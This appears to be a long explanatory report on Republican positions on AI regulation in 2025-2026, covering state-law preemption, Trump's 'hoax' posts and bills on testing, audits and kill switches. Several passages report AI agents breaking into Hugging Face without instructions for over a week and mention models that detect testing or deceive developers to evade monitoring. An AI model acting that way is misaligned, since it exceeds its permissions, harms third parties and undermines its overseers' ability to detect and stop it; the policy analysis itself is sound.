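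The margin greatly exaggerates how many Republicans opposed preemption. At least four Republicans (Blackburn, Collins, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky) had come out against the moratorium by Monday night, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, losing four Republicans left 49 votes for it and 51 against. Once its supporters knew they would lose, they had little reason to go on record for an unpopular measure. Even Cruz voted to delete it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The vote is good evidence that a handful of Republican senators would defy their leaders on preemption, but it is weak evidence of what the other 49 thought.

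The dissenters also won without arguing about loss of control. They said the moratorium would endanger jobs, infringe on states' rights and let deepfakes (realistic fake videos) spread, according to The Markup. A senator could accept all three arguments and still dismiss fears of superintelligence.

### The defense bill

Cruz tried again in September 2025, publishing a plan for AI legislation that was likely to override state laws, Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reported. He also introduced a bill that would let companies seek waivers from federal rules for up to a decade. Hawley, by contrast, said AI companies were already doing "whatever they want" and that individuals and workers were in danger, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025).

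That autumn House Republicans considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress passes this bill every year, so politicians like to attach measures to it that might fail on their own. A senator who objected to preemption would have had to oppose the whole defense bill or persuade the leaders to remove the provision.

The dissenters persuaded the leaders. House Republicans backed away from preempting state AI laws even though the White House was pressing for a federal framework, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*, which names Hawley among several Senate Republicans who had fought preemption. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota called the measure "controversial".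 ARI, an advocacy group with an obvious interest in making its own side look powerful, credited a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. But counting votes is part of Thune's job, and he could have left the provision in if he had thought it was safe.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump turned to an executive order. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money, a threat that had backfired on Cruz. Trump singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. He also told his advisers, including Sacks, to draft a federal law that would override state ones, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure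 and states' own use of AI.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, as DeSantis pointed out before Trump signed this one. Under the Constitution, federal statutes override conflicting state laws, but only Congress can pass federal statutes. The new task force would have to persuade a judge that a state's AI law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute, and Congress has passed hardly any statutes on AI. The threat to withhold money is more practical, though states can argue in court that a president may not add conditions to grants Congress created.

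The order did not stop Democratic-led states from regulating frontier AI. New York's governor signed a safety law later that month. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in the spring of 2026, shortly before Congress received another major federal proposal. Democratic legislators lose little by defying Trump and may gain from it, but Republican legislators depend on his supporters in primaries, so even an order with little legal force could influence them.

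### Florida and Utah

DeSantis has been the most prominent Republican governor to challenge the White House on AI. In December 2025 he proposed an AI "bill of rights" for Floridians, which dealt mainly with consumers and children. It would have given parents more control over their children's use of chatbots, restricted AI therapy and protected people against deepfakes. He also wanted to let local governments refuse data centers. The Florida Senate passed a version of the AI bill in its 2026 regular session. The Florida House, which Republicans also control, did not take it up, and its leaders preferred to leave the subject to Washington.

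Utah came closer to legislating on catastrophic risk. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, sponsored a bill that would have made the largest AI developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and for protecting children. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leadership that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The legislature adjourned in March without passing it.

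Utah had already passed AI laws without such a fight. Governor Cox signed a 2024 law that requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and a 2025 law on mental health chatbots. Fiefia's bill differed mainly in regulating how companies develop frontier AI. If a Republican state had passed such a law, it would have been harder to dismiss frontier AI regulation as a Democratic project. Many state bills die for ordinary reasons, and this one might have failed anyway. Still, the White House got the result it wanted in Utah with a short memo, after Republicans in Congress had twice refused to give it preemption.

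### The White House framework

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative plan that Trump had ordered in December. The White House asked Congress to override state laws that put undue burdens on AI and to stop states from regulating model development. States would keep general laws, such as those against fraud, and could still protect children. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator. This was a poor trade for people worried about losing control of AI, who would give up state laws on frontier AI without getting mandatory federal testing in return.

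Blackburn, who had done more than anyone to defeat the moratorium, was by then promoting her own federal framework, which included child safety measures. Cruz reportedly came to support it, but he probably needed the administration's approval before he could confidently take the package to his committee, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. He was aiming for a July 29 markup, where the committee would amend the bill and vote on it, but he called it off.

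### What would Republican bills do about loss of control?

The first Republican bill to deal with loss of control was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department run a program to test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of harmful incidents, including loss of control. A developer that stayed out of the program, or withheld information the department asked for, could not deploy its system. The choice of department makes some sense because it runs the national laboratories that maintain America's nuclear weapons and have some of the country's fastest computers.

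In September 2026 Hawley said that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The bill would do more than that description suggests, because companies can refuse informal tests and the next president can abandon them.

The day after introducing that bill, Hawley joined the Democrat Dick Durbin in sponsoring the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products so that people could sue when one harmed them. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares a harmful AI product to a defective toy car that injures a child. The bill would give companies a reason to build safer products, but it wouldn't let anyone stop a dangerous model before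 it did damage.

#### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, took a different approach when he and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, days after Trump's June 2026 order on reviews of powerful models. Two other Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, joined them. Under the draft, government-licensed private auditors would check the largest developers twice a year, and a developer that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day.

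In exchange, the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the new national rules.

The draft had critics on both sides, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, said it would turn the minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to loss of control but thought it gave too little protection to justify preempting state laws. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, complained that the audits were too aggressive and might expose trade secrets. The powers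 of the federal center that would run the system would also expire after three years, so the arrangement was closer to a trial than a permanent settlement.

On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Obernolte introduced the frontier AI part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which kept the three-year preemption. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore covers both misuse and loss of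 control.

The bill would require "large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor each year to check that they followed it. That alone is a weak safeguard, because a company can faithfully follow a bad plan. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether the plan was good enough. Franklin said that the bill was aimed at a "handful of companies" and not at startups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). With thresholds this high, Sacks's complaint that safety rules crush small firms hardly applies to the bill.

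The outside body would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage has an expected loss of $10 million, which is less than the value of almost any successful product. But if the possible loss is human extinction, even a tiny probability could outweigh every commercial benefit, so the verdict would depend almost entirely on how likely the auditor thought extinction was. Experts disagree enormously about that likelihood, so two honest auditors could apply the same rule to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

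The July break-in killed nobody, so it probably fell far short of the bill's definition of a catastrophe. It might still have been a "critical safety incident", a category that includes loss of control and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. But the bill doesn't define loss of control. Under a strict definition, OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control of its agents. A regulator who wanted reports of near misses would need a looser definition.

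#### Kill switches

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, have proposed a simpler bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require powerful frontier models to have a mechanism that lets a person shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use it. In September 2026, John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to introduce a separate kill switch bill, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

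A kill switch is easy to explain and bears more directly on loss of control than any audit, but it helps only if someone knows there is a reason to use it. OpenAI's agents were attacking another company for more than a week before OpenAI realized they were its own, though it could presumably have shut them down at any point. A system able to hide its actions or copy itself to other computers would be even harder to stop. Moran and Lieu's bill would therefore work best alongside strict monitoring.

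#### Thune's plan

Thune's plan is the most important of the Republican efforts because he decides what the Senate votes on. He has been working on it with Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text by mid-September 2026, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms that people close to the talks described to Reuters. Developers of the most capable models would have a legal duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The plan would also override state AI laws.

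The bill is strong for a party whose president says AI needs no regulation from Congress, but it is less clear how much it would do about loss of control. Cruz said it addresses catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which usually means misuse. A power to block releases would also come too late if a model escaped while its developer was still testing it, as happened in July.

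Anthropic reportedly helped delay the plan. The senators had nearly agreed on a bill when the company pushed for public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, according to the news service Newsquawk, relaying anonymous sources from Punchbowl News. If the account is right, it conflicts somewhat with Sacks's portrayal of a company that wants as much regulation as it can get. It could also support the more cynical view that Anthropic favors rules that burden it little and resists those that could keep its products off the market.

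#### The SAFE AI Act

Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, backed the strictest of these proposals. On November 19, 2026, she and the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft was out by early December. Maloy said companies should have to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems are widely used. She also said the bill left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Eight months earlier, Utah's legislature had dropped a milder bill after the White House objected.

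Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. That would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the draft is also the first bill to deal directly with AI systems that help build their successors. The government could limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability and require meaningful human oversight of the work. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research, which most predictions of a sudden takeoff depend on.

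The draft's main weakness is delay. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt to a model almost at once, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. By then, the latest models in December 2026 will probably be long obsolete.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Power to block a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley) | Energy Department | Only if the developer doesn't take part in the testing program | No override |
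| Great American AI Act draft (Obernolte) | Private auditors with a government license | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
| Thune and Klobuchar's plan | Negotiators disagree | Yes, but companies can go to court | Overrides state laws |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | States can be stricter |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (no Republican sponsor) | Independent auditors | Yes | States can be stricter |

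### Why has none of them become law?

Stopping preemption in 2025 took four Republican senators, but passing a safety law would take many more. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a safety bill would need 13 Republicans even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus supported it. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, which in the Senate would mean 20 Republicans. Hawley's bill and Maloy's bill each have one Republican sponsor.

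Republican leaders can also prevent a vote. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, the House did pass a bill on how data centers affect electricity costs. House members were about to campaign for reelection, and voters complain about their electricity bills far more often than about rogue AI.

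Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September, writing that swarms of AI agents had removed "lingering doubts" about what such systems could do and that industry-led evaluations were not enough (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Speaker Johnson had already signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before the election. Thune was more receptive, saying that "Congress has a job to do" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Klobuchar had promised in July that she and Thune would advance their bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*), but it did not advance, and by the end of September the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and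 the new Congress (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Preemption is a major obstacle to a federal safety law. Many Republicans will accept federal safety rules only if they replace state laws, and many supporters of safety rules refuse to give those laws up. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. On September 16 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter asking senators for binding safety standards that would leave states free to go further. Its signers, who ranged from the progressive group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, were rejecting the one concession that might have won more Republican support. Their caution is reasonable, because a weak federal law that overrode California's and New York's laws could leave the country with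 less protection than it has now. But their position also makes a federal law less likely as long as Republicans control either chamber or the presidency.

By December the bargaining had moved in the dissenters' direction. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress: the SAFE AI Act draft, a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, and a bill by the California Democrat Adam Schiff that would require a license for every advanced model. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", but the shift is mostly among Democrats. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three bills. Obernolte, who was listed first on the original FRONTIER Act, has not sponsored the version without preemption, though Trahan says they are still talking.

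No Republican-backed bill on loss of control had become law by December 4, 2026, and Hawley and Blumenthal had not gotten the vote they asked for. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. Meanwhile, without a statute, the administration's SI Force, a White House group on AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Obernolte had proposed a similar requirement in June, but a future president could drop the SI Force's requirement without Congress's approval.

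## What happened when Trump called the warnings a hoax?

In one week of September 2026, researchers at Anthropic said AI could kill everyone, the company's chief executive asked for a slowdown, and Trump called the danger a hoax. More than a dozen Republicans in Congress then told reporters they took the risks seriously. Trump spent much of the following month trying to rename AI. Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI, but Congress passed no safety law.

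### The warnings from Anthropic

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded calm in the press admitted their fear in private. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that the post had more than 110 million views within about a day and describes the result as an online panic.

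Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one, Fortune (2026) reported. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

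News reports soon made it unclear who had said what. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) counted three Anthropic researchers, while CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) counted two. Of the three, only Coxon had just quit. Hubinger gave the 10% figure as his own view, but Hawley's letter to Altman that week credited it to all three, which made it sound more like a finding than it was.

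Huamani reports that Coxon had done three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but only four months of that were at Anthropic. Coxon told Axios for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but a public panic about AI would probably not raise their price.

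The word "whistleblower" in that headline overstates what Coxon revealed. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He described models that can detect when people are testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust. He also thought his former colleagues were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this paranoia helped them justify pushing ahead. His resignation is good evidence that some people inside the companies are frightened, but it adds little information about how dangerous the systems are.

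By that weekend, Amodei had published his essay, "We must pace the frontier". He asked for an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and internationally coordinated safeguards, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. He was harder to dismiss as an unhappy employee than a researcher who resigns, because he ran one of the leading companies and was asking for limits on his own business as well as everyone else's.

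### "Negative forces", a hoax and a high IQ

Trump first answered the warnings on Sunday, September 13, in Ireland, where he was attending a golf tournament at his own course. He blamed "a lot of negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". Basu pointed out that it was unclear whom Trump meant, since the calls to slow down were coming from the heads of America's leading AI companies.

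The next day Trump posted about AI repeatedly on his site Truth Social. He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026). He called AI and data centers the greatest engine of economic development in history. He complained that Google wanted to build a huge plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States, though he cited no statement from Google.

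In one post, quoted by Stan (2026) in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". This contradicts Sacks, who says the big AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from smaller rivals. The same rules could hardly do both. If Trump is right about their effect, executives who ask for them are acting against their own interests, which is normally a reason to believe them.

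In three posts within 20 minutes that afternoon, Trump called AI's critics "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and predicted that people would soon discover the critics were working for others who didn't have America's interests at heart. He called himself the "Hoax Buster". Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reports that he also mocked the idea of robots marching into cities and compared the warnings to global warming, the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, all of which he blamed on "Radical Left Dumocrats".

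With these comparisons, Trump signaled to Republicans that the subject was now a test of loyalty. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) describes him as recasting the debate over AI safety in starkly personal terms. But AI risk does not fit easily on a list of Democratic plots. Amodei, whom Trump named, heads a company competing in the AI race that Trump wants America to win. Bannon, who had asked for a ban on superintelligence a year earlier, ran part of Trump's first campaign.

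Trump also treated opposition to AI and opposition to data centers as one conspiracy. The dissenters sometimes combine the two as well, because it makes their movement look bigger. Combining them is risky for Trump because most Republicans don't want a data center in their own community, and a voter who objects to one because of her electricity bill may be surprised to be called part of a conspiracy.

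In one of his September 14 posts, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America already had one. Reese (2026) quotes the post in full in *Donald Trump's High IQ Hoax*, published in a newsletter very hostile to Trump, and ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) summarizes it the same way.

This claim is hard to reconcile with the word "hoax", because a danger that doesn't exist needs no guardrail. Perhaps Trump meant that AI could be dangerous under a weak president but not under him. His administration had, after all, persuaded OpenAI to delay a model that summer. But a president can only stop what he knows about, and in July even OpenAI needed more than a week to find out that its agents were attacking another company. A safeguard that consists of Trump's judgment will also end when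 his term does, in January 2029.

### Had Trump ever been worried?

Trump had sounded more worried in the past. In February 2024, as a candidate, he told Fox Business that AI was maybe the most dangerous thing out there. He was mainly talking about fake videos, after seeing one in which he appeared to endorse a product. In his September 2025 speech to the United Nations, he proposed using AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, and said AI could be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous.

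Both remarks were about people misusing AI, to make fake videos or build weapons, rather than losing control of it. Someone can fear such misuse and, without contradiction, think the idea of machines taking over is nonsense. Trump's June 2026 order on reviewing powerful models also fits that view, since it concerned national security.

One of Trump's earlier statements is harder to reconcile with the hoax posts. In its May 2026 poll, ARI credited him with calling for safeguards against "uncontrolled AI agents". ARI had a strong incentive to make him sound concerned, and a few quoted words don't amount to a doctrine. But uncontrolled agents are what people worried about loss of control fear, and two months later several hundred such agents broke into Hugging Face.

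Trump did change his mind, but by less than a comparison of "most dangerous" with "hoax" suggests. In September he dismissed a robot uprising "and all other things bad", without making an exception for fake videos or hacking.

### What Republican lawmakers said

Over the next few days, MS NOW reporters asked Republicans in Congress whether they agreed with the president. More than a dozen said they took the risks of AI seriously, which MS NOW called "an unusually broad break" with Trump, according to Raw Story's summary of the article. Most of the Republicans accepted that his position shouldn't be the party's, but they struggled to say what the party's position should be.

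Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the bluntest. "It's not a hoax," he said. "It's a real thing." He thought anyone telling the president otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Tillis is retiring from the Senate, so he has less to fear from Trump than most of his colleagues. He was also the only senator who voted in 2025 to keep the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, so a Republican who believes in the danger won't necessarily side with Hawley on what to do about it.

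Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", though he could believe that and still agree with Trump. Among House members, Ralph Norman of South Carolina said he didn't see the concerns as a hoax, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers shouldn't be "cavalier". Nick Langworthy of New York argued, as Hawley did, that Congress has a legitimate role in regulating AI.

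Only one of these answers, from John Kennedy of Louisiana, plainly described loss of control. He called it "the Terminator risk", the possibility that AI systems become something like "an independent species" that doesn't share human values and will "no longer work for us". He was planning a bill to require kill switches.

MS NOW's article can't show how many Republicans disagree with Trump, because its reporters asked only the politicians they could reach. Congress has roughly 270 Republicans, so thirteen of them would be about 5%. Those who answered weren't a random sample, and the bias could run in either direction. A member who agreed with Trump may have seen no benefit in saying so to a left-leaning news channel, and a member who disagreed may have avoided the reporters to stay out of trouble. A proper count would require asking every Republican member the same question and reporting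 how many refused to answer.

The canvass is much better evidence that some Republican politicians would break with Trump on AI. When he attacks an idea as a Democratic hoax, they usually repeat the attack or keep quiet. This time a dozen or so, including some who had stayed close to him on most other issues, contradicted him under their own names seven weeks before an election.

#### Johnson's defense

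House Speaker Mike Johnson took Trump's side but narrowed the president's claim, saying Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". "We've all seen this movie before," Johnson said, complaining that the media was getting worked up over a catastrophe 49 days before an election.

That claim is much easier to defend than the one Trump posted, but it responds to something Hubinger didn't say. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at just over 10% thinks humanity will probably survive. To show that the warning is a hoax, Johnson would have to argue that the chance is extremely small. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths.

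Johnson could have made the better argument that Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment about something that has never happened. Nobody can check it against past cases, and other experts give far lower figures. A legislator can reasonably ask how much policy should rest on such a number. But the uncertainty makes it as hard to be sure the number is too high as to be sure it is right.

In an NBC interview on September 13, the day before Trump's posts, Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development and, like Sacks, said the companies could slow down without Congress. He said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress didn't yet understand. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies to meet as soon as possible and agree on a common approach to safety.

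Such a meeting might have produced voluntary commitments quickly. But Trump would have had to sit down with Amodei and the others to discuss a problem he was about to call a hoax. A voluntary agreement also wouldn't solve the companies' collective-action problem, since any of them could break its promise.

#### Thune and the skeptics

Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a position between Johnson's and Hawley's. For years he has favored a "light touch" on AI, meaning a few rules for the riskiest systems and as little interference as possible with the rest. His plan with Klobuchar, which would legally require developers to test for catastrophic risks and report them, was narrower than many Democrats wanted. But Thune kept negotiating over a legal requirement after the president had declared that AI needed no guardrail except himself.

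Other Republicans reached Trump's conclusion for their own reasons. Raw Story reported on September 23 that the members who dismissed the warnings as a money grab had begun spinning new conspiracy theories about the largest AI companies. Trump had given them a reason for suspicion when he asked why any industry would want to be regulated.

### Disagreements within the administration

Republicans close to Trump gave the public different messages about AI before he gave his own. Before the September dispute, Bessent had promised safety, while Sacks had wanted to let the private sector "cook". Sacks was only an adviser by then, so their remarks aren't quite evidence of two camps fighting inside the White House.

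Vance supported Trump on the day of the hoax posts, but in his "Frankenstein" interview a day or two later, he accepted that Amodei was sincere. Trump had just accused AI's critics of secretly serving other people's interests. If Vance is right, Trump's accusation is wrong about the most prominent critic. Vance didn't point out the difference, and he opposed new powers for a global regulator as firmly as Trump did.

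Trump's posts were even more at odds with the reviews of powerful models that he had ordered three months earlier. Such reviews make sense only if the officials carrying them out believe that a model could do serious harm.

The posts and the reviews are compatible if the reviewers look only for misuse, such as help with hacking or building biological weapons. But tests for misuse can also reveal a risk of losing control of AI. An official could therefore do much of what people worried about that risk want, provided he described the work as national security.

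### AI becomes "super intelligence"

On September 22, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He hoped the rest of the world would follow. He also said "whoever wins super intelligence wins", claimed a large lead over China, promised to encourage the technology and rejected any global control of it, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*.

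Trump's rejection of global control in his United Nations speech mattered more than his calling the warnings a hoax. About ten days before the speech, Amodei had asked for internationally coordinated safeguards. Less than a week before it, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, had told senators that Congress had about a year to act. The usual Republican objection to an American slowdown is that China wouldn't slow down too, and an international agreement is the obvious way to answer it. On September 14, Trump had posted that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had just announced he would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but Trump didn't say where Xi had announced it. Rejecting global control made it harder to find out whether China would accept any limits.

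A week later, on September 29, he signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to switch to "super intelligence" or "SI" in their reports, websites and other public communications. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence' is 'the enemy'*, the order binds nobody else, so companies, newspapers, state governments and Congress can still say "AI". On October 6 the Justice Department told its staff to use the new term, including in court filings "when appropriate". That qualification is sensible because the laws that government lawyers cite still say "artificial intelligence", and an executive order can't rewrite them.

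On October 8 Trump went further, posting that the White House considers anyone who says "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". He did not specify any consequences. Axios found that some White House web pages still used the phrase. Some business leaders accepted the new term. Elon Musk said his company's AI unit would become SpaceXSI, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos told Fox News that "artificial" was not a very flattering word.

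The change creates a problem for anyone who wants to discuss catastrophic risk. Researchers already use "superintelligence" in the much narrower sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized, and much of the debate about loss of control depends on distinguishing a superintelligent system from today's chatbots. The government now uses "super intelligence" for both, including a chatbot that helps a student with homework.

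Whether or not Trump intended it, his new name for AI, "super intelligence," makes the statement that Bannon signed in 2025 sound far more extreme than it was. If a senator proposes to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists know how to control it, he means a system that could outwit everyone on Earth. A voter who learned the word from Trump may think the senator wants to ban the software she uses at work. Trump told the United Nations that "artificial intelligence" makes the technology sound fake, but the new name could also backfire, because people may be more afraid of something their own government calls super intelligence.

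### Hawley's inquiry and the hearing on rogue AI

By September 11, before Trump said anything about a hoax, Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. In his letter to Altman, he asked about the "existential risks" that AI experts were warning of. The left seems to have approved, with reservations, judging by the headline of Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026), which adds that the investigation was "only a start".

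Hawley didn't back down after Trump's posts. On September 30 he chaired a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee hearing, *Rogue AI* (2026), subtitled "Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Superintelligence was an unusual topic for the subcommittee, which is responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, but as chairman Hawley could set the agenda. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) says that his call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House.

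Altman was the witness Hawley most wanted. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Senators would have needed a subpoena to compel him. His absence left the hearing without the person best placed to explain why OpenAI had taken so long to recognize its own agents. AI researchers, cybersecurity experts and legal scholars testified instead. They described how the attack had worked and discussed how to protect government computer systems and who should pay when an agent does damage, according to Liu and to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

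Hawley focused on who should pay. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, announcing that he would introduce a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told him existing law might already give victims some ways to hold developers responsible.

Existing law fits such cases badly because most laws against hacking forbid knowingly or intentionally entering a computer system without permission. In July, no human at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, and a court can't easily say what an AI agent legally knew or intended. The victim of an obvious break-in may therefore be unable to identify anyone who meant to commit it. Hawley's rule would avoid this problem by making the developer liable for what its agent did, regardless of anyone's intent.

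A lawsuit may show how much the existing rules cover. On September 29, the day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer access law. The group wants a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for money. OpenAI acknowledged that the breach was serious but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". Even if the group wins, OpenAI could obey such an order only if it could reliably control its agents, and its failure to do that caused the break-in.

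Liability works quite well for an event like the one in July, because the damage was limited, investigators could identify the company responsible, and that company could afford to pay. It does much less about the risk that AI could kill everyone, which Hawley's earlier testing bill addresses more directly.

Senators at the hearing also disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead. Hawley had firm evidence that AI agents had attacked another company without instructions, but he still had to answer the argument that a slowdown would put China ahead, which Vance and Sacks had been making since long before the attack.

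### What changed in policy?

Trump's posts did not lead to an order to stop reviewing dangerous models, nor did the warnings lead to a slowdown. On September 14, before most of the hoax posts, Basu judged that agreement on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable that year and probably until early 2029, because any significant bill would have to survive Trump's veto. The posts made a veto look more likely. They may also have made it harder for cautious Republicans to vote for a bill, though by the end of September the Senate talks had stalled over older disagreements about state laws and the government's powers.

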